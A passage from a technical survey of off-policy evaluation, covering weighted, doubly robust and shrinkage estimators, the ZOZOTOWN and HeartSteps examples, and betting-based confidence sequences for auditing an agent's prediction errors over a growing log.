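No single round can then dominate the result, but the cap discards part of the target policy. For each action, it removes π − Mp wherever that is positive, along with the same share of the action's error. In the shop, a cap of 2 removes 0.3 of the 0.5 that the target policy gives to B. The standard error falls from 0.027 to 0.013, but the expected result moves from −0.025 to +0.020, which has the wrong sign.

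Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds:

self-normalised audit = Σ w(q − r) / Σ w.

The result can't fall outside the range of the individual errors, and its bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Its variance is approximately the formula above with the signed error subtracted from each q − μ and the final term dropped. This removes most of the noise that comes from drawing too many or too few heavily weighted rounds. The standard error of B's estimated click rate falls from 0.072 to 0.050. In the audit of B, the standard error falls only from 0.052 to 0.050, because subtracting the prediction has already removed most of that noise.

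The direct method averages a reward model's predictions m over the target policy's choices, without using weights. Its variance is usually small, but a longer log won't remove its bias unless the model improves. The doubly robust estimator removes that bias by adding the weighted correction w(r − m). Its variance depends on (m − μ)² + σ², while that of the inverse-probability estimate depends on μ² + σ², so a good model can remove the μ² part but not the reward noise σ². For clicks, μ² + σ² equals μ, so at a click rate of 0.35 per cent the removable part is only 0.35 per cent of the total. If clicks are that rare for every visitor and item, even a perfect model hardly reduces the variance.

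Two further methods alter the weights in the doubly robust correction. Switching keeps a weight up to a threshold τ and sets it to zero above that, leaving the estimate to the model. Shrinkage reduces the weights gradually. The version that Saito and colleagues tested, known as DRos, uses

shrunk weight = λw / (w² + λ).

Setting λ to zero gives the direct method, and a very large λ gives the ordinary doubly robust estimator. Large weights shrink so much that they end up below moderate ones. With λ = 25, a weight of 5 becomes 2.5, but a weight of 50 becomes about 0.5. The bias of both methods is the model's error on each action multiplied by the part of the weight that the method removes.

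These methods make sense when the analyst has good reason to trust the model. In an audit, the model may be the agent being audited. The direct method then subtracts the agent's estimate from itself, so it always gives an error of zero. Switching and shrinkage rely on the agent being right about the actions it rarely takes, which the audit most needs to check. The table shows the effect in the shop, with a uniform target policy, 1,000 rounds and a true signed error of −0.025.

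| Method | Expected result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | −0.025 | 0.027 |
| Self-normalised weights | about −0.025 | 0.027 |
| Doubly robust, separate and perfect model | −0.025 | 0.026 |
| Weights clipped at 2 | +0.020 | 0.013 |
| Shrinkage, λ = 25, agent's own predictions | +0.012 | 0.015 |
| Switching, τ = 2, agent's own predictions | +0.050 | 0.008 |
| Direct method, agent's own predictions | 0 | 0 |

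An auditor can safely use plain or self-normalised weights, or a doubly robust estimate with a separate model fitted to other data. Clipping is defensible if the auditor also reports how much it discarded, but it is only worthwhile when that amount is very small. In the shop, the discarded share is 0.3 and B's error could be anywhere from −0.60 to +0.40, so the true signed error could lie between −0.16 and +0.14 even before allowing for chance. The usual 95 per cent interval without clipping is narrower, running from about −0.08 to +0.03.

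### How the estimators did on ZOZOTOWN's log

Saito and colleagues resampled each log 200 times, applied each estimator to every resample, and compared the results with the other policy's live click rate. The next table gives the root mean squared error in clicks per 1,000 impressions for the campaign with all 80 items. The live rates on that scale are 3.5 for Random and 5.0 for Thompson sampling.

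| Estimator | Random's rate from 10,000 Thompson rows | From 300,000 | Thompson's rate from 10,000 Random rows | From 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability | 1.90 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Self-normalised | 1.64 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Direct method | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| Doubly robust | 1.20 | 0.48 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| DRos | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.13 | 0.51 |

Assuming that the two policies had the same click rate would give an error of 1.5. With 300,000 rows from Random's log, the direct method did no better. In both directions, its error grew as the sample got larger, while every other estimator improved. The weighted estimate from 300,000 Thompson sampling rows was about as accurate as an estimate from showing Random's choices to visitors for 14,000 impressions.

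With 300,000 rows from Thompson sampling's log, DRos had the lowest error in all three campaigns (the other two covered men's and women's clothes). With rows from Random's log, it didn't have the lowest error in any of them. Self-normalised weights did slightly better in two campaigns, and the direct method did much better in the women's campaign. Large weights probably explain some of the difference. Random shows every item with a probability of 1/80, so no weight from its log can exceed 80. Thompson sampling may show an unpopular item much less often, so weights from its log can be much larger.

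DRos also depends on λ, which an analyst has to choose without knowing the true answer. For the estimate of Random's rate, the automatic tuning method selected a λ of 10,000, although 1,000 would have cut the error by about a quarter. Switching gave the same results as the doubly robust estimator throughout this comparison, apparently because its tuned threshold was too high to affect the weights.

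The quality of the reward model mattered more than the choice between these estimators. When Random's rate was estimated from 300,000 rows, the doubly robust error was 0.48 with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, but 2.25 with logistic regression, much worse than using no model at all. As the variance formula implies, a large weight also multiplies the model's mistakes. In the workshop paper, Saito and colleagues used a logistic regression model that predicted clicks no better than the average click rate did, and they found that simple weighting often beat both switching and shrinkage.

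The results also suggest that the weighted estimates were still somewhat biased, even though the probabilities were known. When the sample from Random's log grew thirtyfold, the inverse-probability error fell from 1.10 to 0.47. If the error were due only to chance, it would have fallen to about 0.20. All the resamples come from the same week's log, whose own chance error should be about 0.1, which is too small to explain the gap. The remaining bias may come from the simulated probabilities or the effects of neighbouring items.

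The shared log also weakens the paper's significance tests. They measure how stable a ranking is under resampling, so they can't establish that it would hold in another week or shop. Neither policy used information about the visitor, so the comparison doesn't test the harder case in which the probabilities vary with the context.

### A narrow interval from 10,000 impressions

The error of a single estimate is unknown in practice, so an analyst has to rely on its confidence interval. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (August 2026) checks these intervals on a small public sample of the ZOZOTOWN log, with about 10,000 impressions. The target was Thompson sampling's click rate, which the paper puts at 0.00420. The direct method's 95 per cent interval ran from 0.00438 to 0.00474 and missed that value. The intervals from plain weights, self-normalised weights and the doubly robust estimator all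 contained it, but were about twenty times as wide. Like the direct method's interval, those from the shrinkage estimators were narrow and missed the value.

The direct method's interval is narrow because it reflects how much the model's average prediction varies between samples and doesn't account for the model being wrong. The weighted intervals were about 0.008 wide, nearly twice the click rate, so they contained the right answer but were too wide to pin it down.

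The sample is too small to prove that the direct method missed. The "true" rate of 0.00420 is an average over the sample, and if that average covers 10,000 impressions, it is based on about 42 clicks. Its 95 per cent interval would then run from about 0.0029 to 0.0055, which contains the direct method's entire interval. The full log, with 12.2 million impressions, gives a much more reliable rate of 0.0050. The direct method's interval lies above the sample's rate but below the full log's. A single interval also can't show how often the method would fail.

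Better evidence comes from public datasets where the correct answer is known. In one test, forest cover records were treated as 15,000 rounds of choosing among seven actions. The direct method's interval was 0.679 to 0.688, which missed the true value of 0.729. The inverse-probability and doubly robust intervals were about six times as wide and contained the true value. In simulations, the direct method's error did not shrink as the log grew. The paper attributes the problem to a poor model combined with limited overlap, and acknowledges that a richer model could reduce it.

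### Actions that the log never shows

No weighting can correct for actions whose selection probability was zero. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) give the resulting bias. The inverse-probability estimate in effect counts the rewards of those actions as zero, so it is too low by their expected reward multiplied by the target policy's probability of choosing them.

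An audit loses the corresponding errors, but it can still put limits on them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the missing part of the signed error lies between

Σ π(q − 1) and Σ πq,

where the sums run over the actions that the log never shows. The auditor can calculate both limits if the log holds the agent's estimates for every action. They differ by the unobserved share of the target policy times the range of the reward. In the shop, suppose that B had never appeared. A contributes +0.05 under the uniform target policy, and B could contribute anything from −0.30 to +0.20, so the signed error lies between −0.25 and +0.25.

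Such limits are often too wide to be useful when clicks are rare. If a policy never showed 4 of ZOZOTOWN's 80 items, a uniform target policy would choose an unobserved item 5 per cent of the time. The limits would then be 5 percentage points apart, although the click rate is only about a third of a point. Assuming that no item has a click rate above 2 per cent would narrow the gap to 0.1 points, but the log has no data on the missing items to test that assumption.

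Tanaka and colleagues make a different assumption for systems that always show the same ranked list in a given context. Their estimator relies on people not always clicking on the same item, and weights each reward by the item's click probability under the new policy divided by its click probability under the old one. In their example, the old policy always puts a certain item third, where 20 per cent of visitors click on it. The new policy often places it higher, which raises the click probability to 48 per cent and gives a weight of 2.4.

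This method applies to rewards that follow a click, such as a purchase. It is unbiased if every item that people might click under the new policy also had some chance of a click under the old one, and if the average value of a click on an item doesn't depend on the rest of the list. An item that the old policy left off the page fails the first condition. The analyst must also know how often people would click items in lists that nobody has seen, which in practice requires a model. Errors in the ratios of those click probabilities carry over into the result.

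### Choosing the probabilities in advance

An auditor who can influence the logging policy can avoid many of these problems. If c is the bracketed part of the variance formula, the sum Σ π²c/p is smallest when p is proportional to π√c. For the value of a policy with click rewards, c is the click rate μ, and Douglas and colleagues prove that the best logging probabilities are proportional to π√μ.

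They illustrate this with two items that people accept 90 and 10 per cent of the time. If the target policy shows the popular item with probability 0.9, the best logging policy shows it with probability 0.96. If the target probability is 0.1, the best logging probability is 0.25. The resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from running the target policy, and the shop earns at least as much during the logging period. If there are several target policies, the designer replaces π with the root mean square of their probabilities. Running the target policy protects best against the worst case when the rewards are unknown, and uniform randomisation does so when the target policy is unknown as well.

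The best design for an audit is different because c is then (q − μ)² + σ². Both items in the example have a reward variance of 0.09, so if the agent's predictions are roughly right, the most precise audit comes from logging with the target policy's own probabilities, 0.9 or 0.1. In the banner shop, the best choice for a uniform target policy is close to an even split, which would reduce the standard error from 0.027 to 0.016. Just raising B's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce it to 0.020.

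But the designer doesn't know the true rewards beforehand and has to use predictions. Douglas and colleagues show in simulations that noisy predictions can make the estimate less precise than one from running the target policy. They recommend moving each prediction towards the average for its context, and moving it further when the predictions are noisier. Auditors have another reason for caution if the predictions come from the agent they are checking, because the log would then hold less data on the actions that the agent underrates.

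Leaving actions out altogether can also reduce the error in evaluating a policy, but the log then contains no evidence about the agent's errors on those actions. In a simulation with 100,000 actions and 1,000 observations, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a target policy that chose among the 200 best actions. They compared three simple families of logging policy. The best policy chose evenly among the 181 actions with the highest predicted rewards and never tried the other 99,819. Its mean squared error was about a fiftieth of that of the best softmax policy, a common rule that favours high predictions but gives every action some chance.

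A minimum selection probability for every action would prevent such gaps, and in a large log it can be very small. Thompson sampling served 12.2 million impressions at ZOZOTOWN, so a minimum of 0.14 per cent would have given each of the 80 items at least about 17,000 impressions, as many as it had in Random's log. This would have taken up at most 11 per cent of the traffic.

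## A continuously monitored recommender: error bounds and confidence sequences

In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) consider a company that runs a contextual bandit and has a new policy that might replace it. The company uses the growing log to estimate the new policy's reward, and switches to it as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They call this gated deployment. The operator may check the estimate every hour, so the error bounds have to hold however often someone looks. An auditor who tracks the agent's signed error as the log grows has the same problem.

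### Bounds for a fixed sample

The problem is simpler if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. In the banner shop, the "always B" audit averages 1,000 terms of the form w(q − r). A term is −6 if the visitor clicks on B, +4 if the visitor sees B and doesn't click, and 0 if the shop shows A. The average is −0.15 and the variance of a single term is 2.68. The usual 95 per cent interval treats the average as normally distributed and has a half-width of 0.10. The normal approximation can fail if the system adapts its probabilities as it learns.

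Hoeffding's inequality holds at any sample size and uses only the range of the terms. If every term lies in an interval of length c, and α is the permitted chance of missing the truth, then

half-width = c √( ln(2/α) / 2n ).

Here c is 10 and the half-width is 0.43. If the shop had shown B with probability 0.01, c would be 100 and the half-width would be 4.3. That bound would be useless because the error for B must lie between −0.60 and +0.40 anyway.

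Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ²:

half-width = √( 2σ² ln(2/α) / n ) + b ln(2/α) / 3n,

where b is the furthest that a term can fall from its mean, 5.85 in the shop. The two parts come to 0.141 and 0.007. The range now matters much less, because it appears only in a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

In practice the auditor doesn't know σ². Empirical Bernstein bounds use the sample variance instead, and pay for it with a larger second part. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, use a bound of this kind to decide when a simulation has run for long enough. Maurer and Pontil's version is

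half-width = √( 2s² ln(4/α) / n ) + 7c ln(4/α) / 3(n − 1),

where s² is the sample variance. The table applies all four methods to the shop.

| Method | Half-width after 1,000 rounds | Rounds typically needed to rule out zero error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.10 | 460 |
| Bernstein, variance known | 0.15 | 970 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.26 | 2,200 |
| Hoeffding | 0.43 | 8,200 |

### Why repeated looks break the interval

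Suppose the interval still includes zero after 1,000 rounds, so the auditor collects another 1,000 and recalculates it. The sample size now depends on the data, so the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies. A single calculation has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value. Over ten evenly spaced calculations, the chance of at least one miss rises to about 19 per cent, and if the auditor never stops recalculating, a miss is certain. An operator who switches policy the first time the interval looks favourable selects for those misses.

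A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary interval, which has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at each sample size taken separately.

This is equivalent to being right 95 per cent of the time under any rule for when to stop. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a short proof. If the interval is wrong when the operator stops, it was wrong in at least one round, so a confidence sequence's guarantee holds under every stopping rule. Conversely, one possible rule is to stop at the first wrong interval. Nobody could follow this rule in practice, but it is mathematically valid, and a guarantee that holds under it must cover every round.

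The crudest way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted error among the rounds. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this with Hoeffding's inequality. The auditor could allow an error of α/(n(n + 1)) at round n, which sums to α over all rounds. In the shop, the Hoeffding half-width at round 1,000 would then grow from 0.43 to 0.94, and Bernstein's from 0.15 to 0.34. Most of this increase is unnecessary, because the intervals at rounds 1,000 and 1,001 use nearly the same data, so the second is unlikely to miss the true value if the first contains it.

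### Betting against a candidate value

Karampatziakis and colleagues avoid the waste by treating the problem as a betting game. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a claim about the policy. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the sceptic's wealth is unlikely to grow large.

Suppose the claim is that visitors click on B exactly 40 per cent of the time, as the agent estimates. The sceptic thinks the true rate is higher. Whenever the shop shows B, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by 1.3 if the visitor clicks and by 0.8 otherwise. If the claim is true, the expected factor is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. But the true rate is 55 per cent. After a typical 1,000 rounds, with 55 clicks in 100 showings of B, the sceptic's wealth has grown by a factor of 1.3⁵⁵ × 0.8⁴⁵, or about 80.

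By Ville's inequality, this wealth can be used as a measure of evidence. Fair bets yield no expected profit under any stopping rule, so if the sceptic stops on reaching a wealth of 20, the expected final wealth is at most 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in twenty, and in general the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every round and reject the claim the first time it reaches 20. In the shop, that would typically take about 680 rounds.

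The same argument works for a log from an agent that learns. Let Zᵢ be the i-th weighted error, wᵢ(qᵢ − rᵢ), and let eᵢ be its expected value given everything before the draw. As in the proof that the audit is unbiased, the difference Zᵢ − eᵢ has an expected value of zero. Multiplying it by a bet λᵢ, also chosen from the earlier data, keeps the expected value at zero, so the factor 1 + λᵢ(Zᵢ − eᵢ) has an expected value of 1, and the product of these factors is a martingale. Ville's inequality applies as long as no factor can be negative. In the example, eᵢ was zero and λᵢ was −0.05, negative because the sceptic was betting on underestimation.

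To obtain an interval, the auditor runs one such game against every possible value and keeps the values that have not yet made the sceptic rich. For the value v of a policy, Karampatziakis and colleagues define the wealth as

Kₜ(v) = Π [ 1 + λ₁(wᵢ − 1) + λ₂(wᵢrᵢ − v) ],

where the product runs over the first t rounds and both bets can change from round to round. The confidence sequence at time t is the set of values for which Kₜ(v) is at most 1/α. If the policy's value is constant, a value that drops out can stay out, so the interval never has to widen.

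The bet on wᵢ − 1 helps because it can cancel some of the noise, even though the average weight is known to be 1. If λ₁ = −vλ₂, the terms without a weight cancel and the factor becomes 1 + λ₂wᵢ(rᵢ − v). The sceptic then neither wins nor loses when the shop shows A. With a bet on wᵢrᵢ − v alone, the sceptic loses a little each time the shop shows A. Under the best constant bets, rejecting a value of 0.40 for "always B" would take about 1,140 rounds with that bet alone and 660 with both.

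The guarantee holds for any rule that sets the bets from past data, but poor bets give wide intervals. Finding the bets that would have earned most so far is slow because they must be recalculated for every value of v. Karampatziakis and colleagues instead use a simpler lower bound on the wealth, never risk more than half the wealth on a single outcome, and bet against the values at the edge of the current interval. On 500,000 simulated rounds, this method took 32 seconds. A version that chose separate bets for 200 values of v took nearly three hours, and its intervals were only slightly narrower in most cases.

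### Large weights and truncated predictions

The limits on the two bets depend on the largest possible weight, which an operator may not know if the agent keeps changing its probabilities. The largest weight can also be much larger than most of the others. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients but 1/1,000 to a small high-risk group. Most of the weights for the new treatment are 5, but a bound based on the maximum would use 1,000.

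Betting separately in each direction avoids the problem. A sceptic who bets that the policy is worth more than v loses most when the weighted reward is zero. That loss depends only on v and the bet, and a large weight can only increase the winnings. To bet that the policy is worth less than v, the sceptic replaces each reward r with 1 − r and bets that the policy's value under the new rewards is more than 1 − v.

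Reward predictions complicate this. A doubly robust term includes w(r − m), where m is the predicted reward, and a visitor who doesn't click can make it as low as −wm. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap each prediction at k/w, where w is the weight for that action and k is a number chosen from past data. Writing m̃ for the capped prediction, each round contributes

φ = w(r − m̃) + Σₐ π(a | x) m̃(x, a),

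which can't fall below −k. The lower end of the interval is the smallest v for which

Π [ 1 + λᵢ(φᵢ − v) ] < 1/α,

with each bet at least zero and less than 1/(v + k). This upper limit keeps every factor positive. The cap doesn't introduce bias, because the sum adds back exactly what the weighted prediction takes away on average.

In the shop, B has a weight of 10 under "always B", so k = 2 would cap the prediction for B at 0.2. A larger k lets the predictions remove more noise but forces the sceptic to bet less. In simulations with easily predicted rewards, Waudby-Smith and colleagues found that a larger k gave wider intervals early on and narrower ones later. They suggest, among other options, setting k to the median of the past weights.

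### Constant values and drifting averages

The product formula assumes that the policy's expected reward, given the past, is the same in every round. This assumption often fails in recommender systems because readers' interests change. When Waudby-Smith and colleagues changed the expected reward abruptly at round 1,000 of a simulation, the betting intervals stopped covering its running average.

This happens because the suggested bets shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t, which gives early rounds more influence. If a policy earns 0.3 per round for 1,000 rounds and 0.7 per round for the next 1,000, the first half would have about 70 per cent of the influence, so the interval would centre on about 0.42 instead of the true average of 0.50.

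A second theorem covers the running average however the value changes. Let ξᵢ be the i-th term, scaled so that it can't fall more than 1 below a prediction ξ̂ᵢ made from earlier rounds, and let mᵢ be its true mean. For any fixed λ between 0 and 1, the quantity

exp[ λ(ξᵢ − mᵢ) − ψ(λ)(ξᵢ − ξ̂ᵢ)² ], with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ,

has an expected value of at most 1. Multiplying these quantities adds their exponents, so the means enter only through their sum. Ville's inequality also holds for wealth that tends to shrink, and it gives, for all t at once,

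average of mᵢ ≥ average of ξᵢ − [ ln(1/α) + ψ(λ)Vₜ ] / λt,

where Vₜ is the sum of the squared prediction errors. This is an empirical Bernstein bound that holds at every round.

A single λ gives a tight bound only around one sample size. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore average over many values of λ. They also give a closed-form bound that uses different values for different stretches of the log. The width of this bound shrinks at the best possible rate as the log grows, but the averaged bound was much narrower in their simulations. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) offers another closed-form bound for drifting means, the tightest its authors had found for samples of up to about a million.

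These intervals describe the rounds already in the log and don't show when the value changed or what it will be tomorrow. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) uses confidence sequences in the same way, to track how often a forecasting method's prediction sets have missed so far, and notes that any confidence sequence works if it allows the mean to change.

### Confidence sequences for signed errors

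Karampatziakis, Waudby-Smith and their colleagues state their theorems for rewards. The following adaptation to signed errors is a derivation from their results. Let Z = w(q − r), and suppose that no weight can exceed W. Then Z lies between −W and W, so

Y = (Z + W) / 2W

lies between 0 and 1. If the signed error is e, the mean of Y is (e + W)/2W. Any confidence sequence for the mean of a bounded variable gives limits l and u for the mean of Y, and the limits for the signed error are 2Wl − W and 2Wu − W. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) rescales weighted scores in a similar way before betting on them. It points out that the maximum weight directly multiplies the width of a Hoeffding interval but not that of a betting interval, which adapts to the observed variance.

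If W is unknown, the auditor can start from the agent's claimed value. The log shows exactly what the agent claimed for the contexts that arrived. If L and U are the limits for the policy's average value in those same contexts, then

average claim − U ≤ average signed error ≤ average claim − L.

The proof for drifting averages still works if we treat the current context as part of the past. If φ uses the agent's own estimates as its reward predictions, and k is large enough that none of them are capped, the claim minus φ is the usual w(q − r).

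A learning agent changes its estimates, so its signed error changes even if its customers don't. The auditor therefore needs the theorem for running averages. The constant-value theorem suits an agent whose estimates are frozen, in a setting where the average error is steady.

In the shop, a constant bet of 0.05 in each direction gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.30 to −0.01 after a typical 1,000 rounds. This is about 40 per cent wider than the normal interval, but no wider than Bernstein's fixed-sample interval, because this size of bet suits a log of about 1,000 rounds. If the auditor kept the same bet forever, the half-width would never fall below about 0.07, so the bets have to shrink as the log grows. The running-average formula, also tuned for 1,000 rounds, gives an interval from about −0.31 to just above zero. Allowing for drift therefore widens the interval only slightly here,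 but enough to make the result inconclusive.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses a closely related method. It compares an easily obtained proxy score F with an outcome Y that analysts check with known probabilities, and builds a confidence sequence for the mean of Y − F, which is the negative of the proxy's mean signed error.

### Switching on a lower bound

For gated deployment, the operator needs the difference between the new policy's value and the current policy's. The current policy's rewards are already in the log, so Karampatziakis and colleagues bet on wr − r. The operator switches to the new policy when the lower end of the interval rises above zero, and discards it if the upper end falls below zero. If the difference is constant, the chance of ever switching to a worse policy is at most α.

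They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the policy chose a label and received a reward of 1 if it was correct. The current policy was a simple classifier with enough added randomness to give every label a probability of at least 0.01. The new policy was more flexible and earned about 0.17 more per image. With α set to 0.01 and the results averaged over five runs, the logged data were enough to justify the switch after 657 images. A sequential A/B test, which used both policies on live cases, needed 440 images, 220 for each policy.

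The log needed about 50 per cent more data, but collecting it did not require deploying the new policy. If the new policy had been worse, an A/B test would have exposed users to it, while gated deployment would not. The difference of 0.17 is much larger than most improvements to a mature system. Since the number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, an improvement of 0.017 would take about 66,000 rounds.

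The same paper measured how much the guarantee widens the intervals. On 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 rounds, the 95 per cent intervals covered the true value slightly more than 95 per cent of the time, so they were only slightly wider than necessary. Betting only on the weighted reward produced more conservative intervals. In the digit experiment, a reward predictor greatly improved the lower limit but made the upper limit somewhat worse. Splitting the starting wealth between games with and without the predictor made each limit nearly as good as the better of the two alternatives.

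Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the comparison to any two policies and to differences that drift. They combine the two weights, w₁ and w₂, in the variable

θ = w₁r − [ 1 − w₂(1 − r) ],

whose mean is the difference between the policies' values and which can't fall below −1. The sceptic then bets against the claim that the first policy has been no better on average so far. In one simulation, the first policy was ahead at several points, but its average lead first became positive at round 2,037. The test rejected the claim shortly afterwards, despite checks at every round. For an operator, however, a positive average is weaker grounds for switching than a constant advantage, because the new policy may have earned its lead under conditions that have passed.

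*The Certification Exponent* (2026) studies the same decision for a dialogue system, where the reward comes after a whole conversation, so the weight is a product of one ratio per step and can become very large. The method bets on the new policy's weighted advantage and also places fair bets on the logged actions, at the odds the old policy gave them. The bet on w − 1 is a simple example of the second kind.

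### Many policies or many groups

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate favours policies whose estimates are noisy. Kuzborskij and colleagues instead choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its value. Their bound applies to self-normalised estimates from a fixed sample. Because the selection probabilities are known, they can measure how unstable the weights are by repeatedly redrawing actions for the logged contexts. In their experiments, the bound was tighter than competing bounds and led to better choices, but it assumes that exactly one action in each context earns a reward.

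For continuous monitoring, *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* builds a confidence sequence for each of m policies, allowing each an error of α/m. It eliminates a policy when that policy's interval lies entirely below another's. With probability at least 1 − α, it never eliminates the best policy. Dividing the error widens the intervals fairly slowly as m grows, because the effect is logarithmic. In the main part of Bernstein's formula, each interval is about 25 per cent wider with eight policies than with one, and 50 per cent wider with a hundred.

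How long it takes to find the best policy depends mainly on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to

[ ln m + ln ln(1/Δ) ] / Δ².

In simulations, researchers compared the sequential method with a fixed sample planned to find the best policy 90 per cent of the time if its lead was of a certain size. When the true lead was 25 per cent larger than planned, the sequential method needed about 20 per cent fewer observations. When the lead was two to three times as large as planned, it needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer.

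The paper also reanalysed a misinformation experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. The reanalysis compared eight policies, each of which gave everyone the same treatment. The method eliminated video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 users, and the control condition after about 13,000. Three policies remained at the end, including the two that the original study had found most effective. These eliminations rely on each policy's value staying constant. If the values drift, the intervals still cover each policy's average value so far, but a policy that was worse in the past may now be the best.

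An auditor checking many individual estimates for faults may accept a few false alarms. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that the sceptic's wealth is well suited to procedures that limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases, even when every test uses the same log. Suppose the auditor tests the estimates for 80 shop items and allows an expected share of 5 per cent. To flag ten items, the auditor needs a wealth of at least 80/(10 × 0.05) = 160 for each. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm to 5 per cent, by dividing that error equally among the 80 tests, would require a wealth of 80/0.05 = 1,600 for each.

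Separate intervals for groups of users are wider, because they also divide the data. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares an interval for an overall average with one built from separate intervals for J equally important groups. In a simple symmetrical case, the second is at least √J times as wide. With Yahoo's 18 groups of readers, it would be more than four times as wide. An auditor who needs only the overall error should therefore pool the data.

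Sometimes the auditor needs to certify that the error is below a limit in every group. Hait points out that this doesn't require dividing α among the groups. If the certificate is false, at least one group is over the limit, and that group must have passed its own test by mistake. Each group can therefore be tested at the full α, but all of them have to pass.

Finding out whether there is a fault anywhere requires a different approach. In *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) let the analyst choose which source of data to sample next. They test the claim that no source has an effect, and show that their tests can do about as well as if the analyst had known from the start which source would provide the strongest evidence. An auditor who controls the randomisation could use this method to concentrate on the actions that look most suspicious.

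## HeartSteps: adaptive randomisation and ordinary statistics

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. Up to five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's situation, and a wristband then counts their steps. Researchers have tested it in a series of trials over about a decade. In some of these, the app learned from people's responses and changed its probability of sending a suggestion. Learning may help the participants, but it makes some ordinary statistical methods, including the average, unreliable.

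### Fixed and learned probabilities

The first trial, V1, lasted 42 days, involved 37 sedentary adults and used fixed probabilities. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) gives the probability of a suggestion as 0.30, whereas *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60–40 split between some type of suggestion and none. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* reports that V1 had two types of suggestion, so the figures would agree if each type had a probability of 0.30. An auditor would first have to establish whether the 0.30 applies to each type or to both together, because a mistake would make the weights wrong by a factor of two.

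V2 and V3 used a learning algorithm and recruited adults with stage 1 hypertension. Gazi and colleagues also list a fourth trial, in adults with obesity, but they don't say in their case study how it set its probabilities. HeartSteps II is a different trial from V2; it ran for a year in Southern California and is described in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*.

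Each night, the V2 algorithm updates its estimate of how much a suggestion would raise the logarithm of the person's step count over the next half hour. It then calculates the probability that this benefit exceeds the likely harm from tiring the person with messages. It limits that probability to between 0.1 and 0.8 and sends a suggestion with the resulting probability. Liao and colleagues chose the limits partly so that analysts could reweight the data later. No weight can exceed 10 when the app sends a suggestion or 5 when it doesn't. The app never sends a suggestion when the person is unavailable, for example while driving, so an audit can cover only the times when the person is available.

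The algorithm also uses the known probabilities in its own learning. Its model multiplies the effect of a suggestion by A − p, where A is 1 if the app sends one and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability of sending. Given the past, A − p averages zero, so errors in modelling how much people walk without a suggestion don't bias the estimated effect, provided that the model of the effect itself is right.

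A learning trial can also include fixed randomisation. In the hypertension trial described in *Did we personalize?* (2023), 91 users went through three periods. In the second, which lasted a week, the trial sent suggestions with fixed probabilities, so ordinary averages are safe to use for that week.

### Why ordinary averages come out too low

Suppose two actions, A and B, each succeed half the time. The system tries each once and gives a third trial to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. The table shows how this affects A's average.

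| A's first trial | Chance that A gets the third trial | Expected final average for A |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| Failure | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The two rows are equally likely, so A's expected average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5, and the same is true of B. An action usually gets another trial after a lucky start, which tends to pull its average back towards 0.5, but it usually doesn't get one after an unlucky start, so its average stays low. If an agent correctly estimated both success rates at 0.5, averaging q − r over each action's own trials would suggest that it overestimated both by 0.0625.

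The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of trials an action gets, M the average of its rewards and μ its true mean. Each trial adds a reward with expected value μ, whatever happened before, so the expected total E[NM] equals μE[N]. Subtracting E[N]E[M] from both sides and rearranging gives

E[M] − μ = −Cov(N, M) / E[N],

provided that every action gets at least one trial. If good results lead to more trials, N and M rise together and the average is too low. With fixed probabilities, as in V1, N doesn't depend on the rewards and the bias disappears.

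Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*. It applies to selection rules that meet two conditions: a better record never makes an action less likely to be chosen, and when an action is not chosen, its record does not affect which other action is.

The formula also implies that the bias can't exceed the standard deviation of M multiplied by the ratio of N's standard deviation to its mean. If the number of trials would barely change from one run of the experiment to the next, the bias is small compared with the ordinary noise. But it can be serious when whether an action gets ten trials or a thousand depends on early luck.

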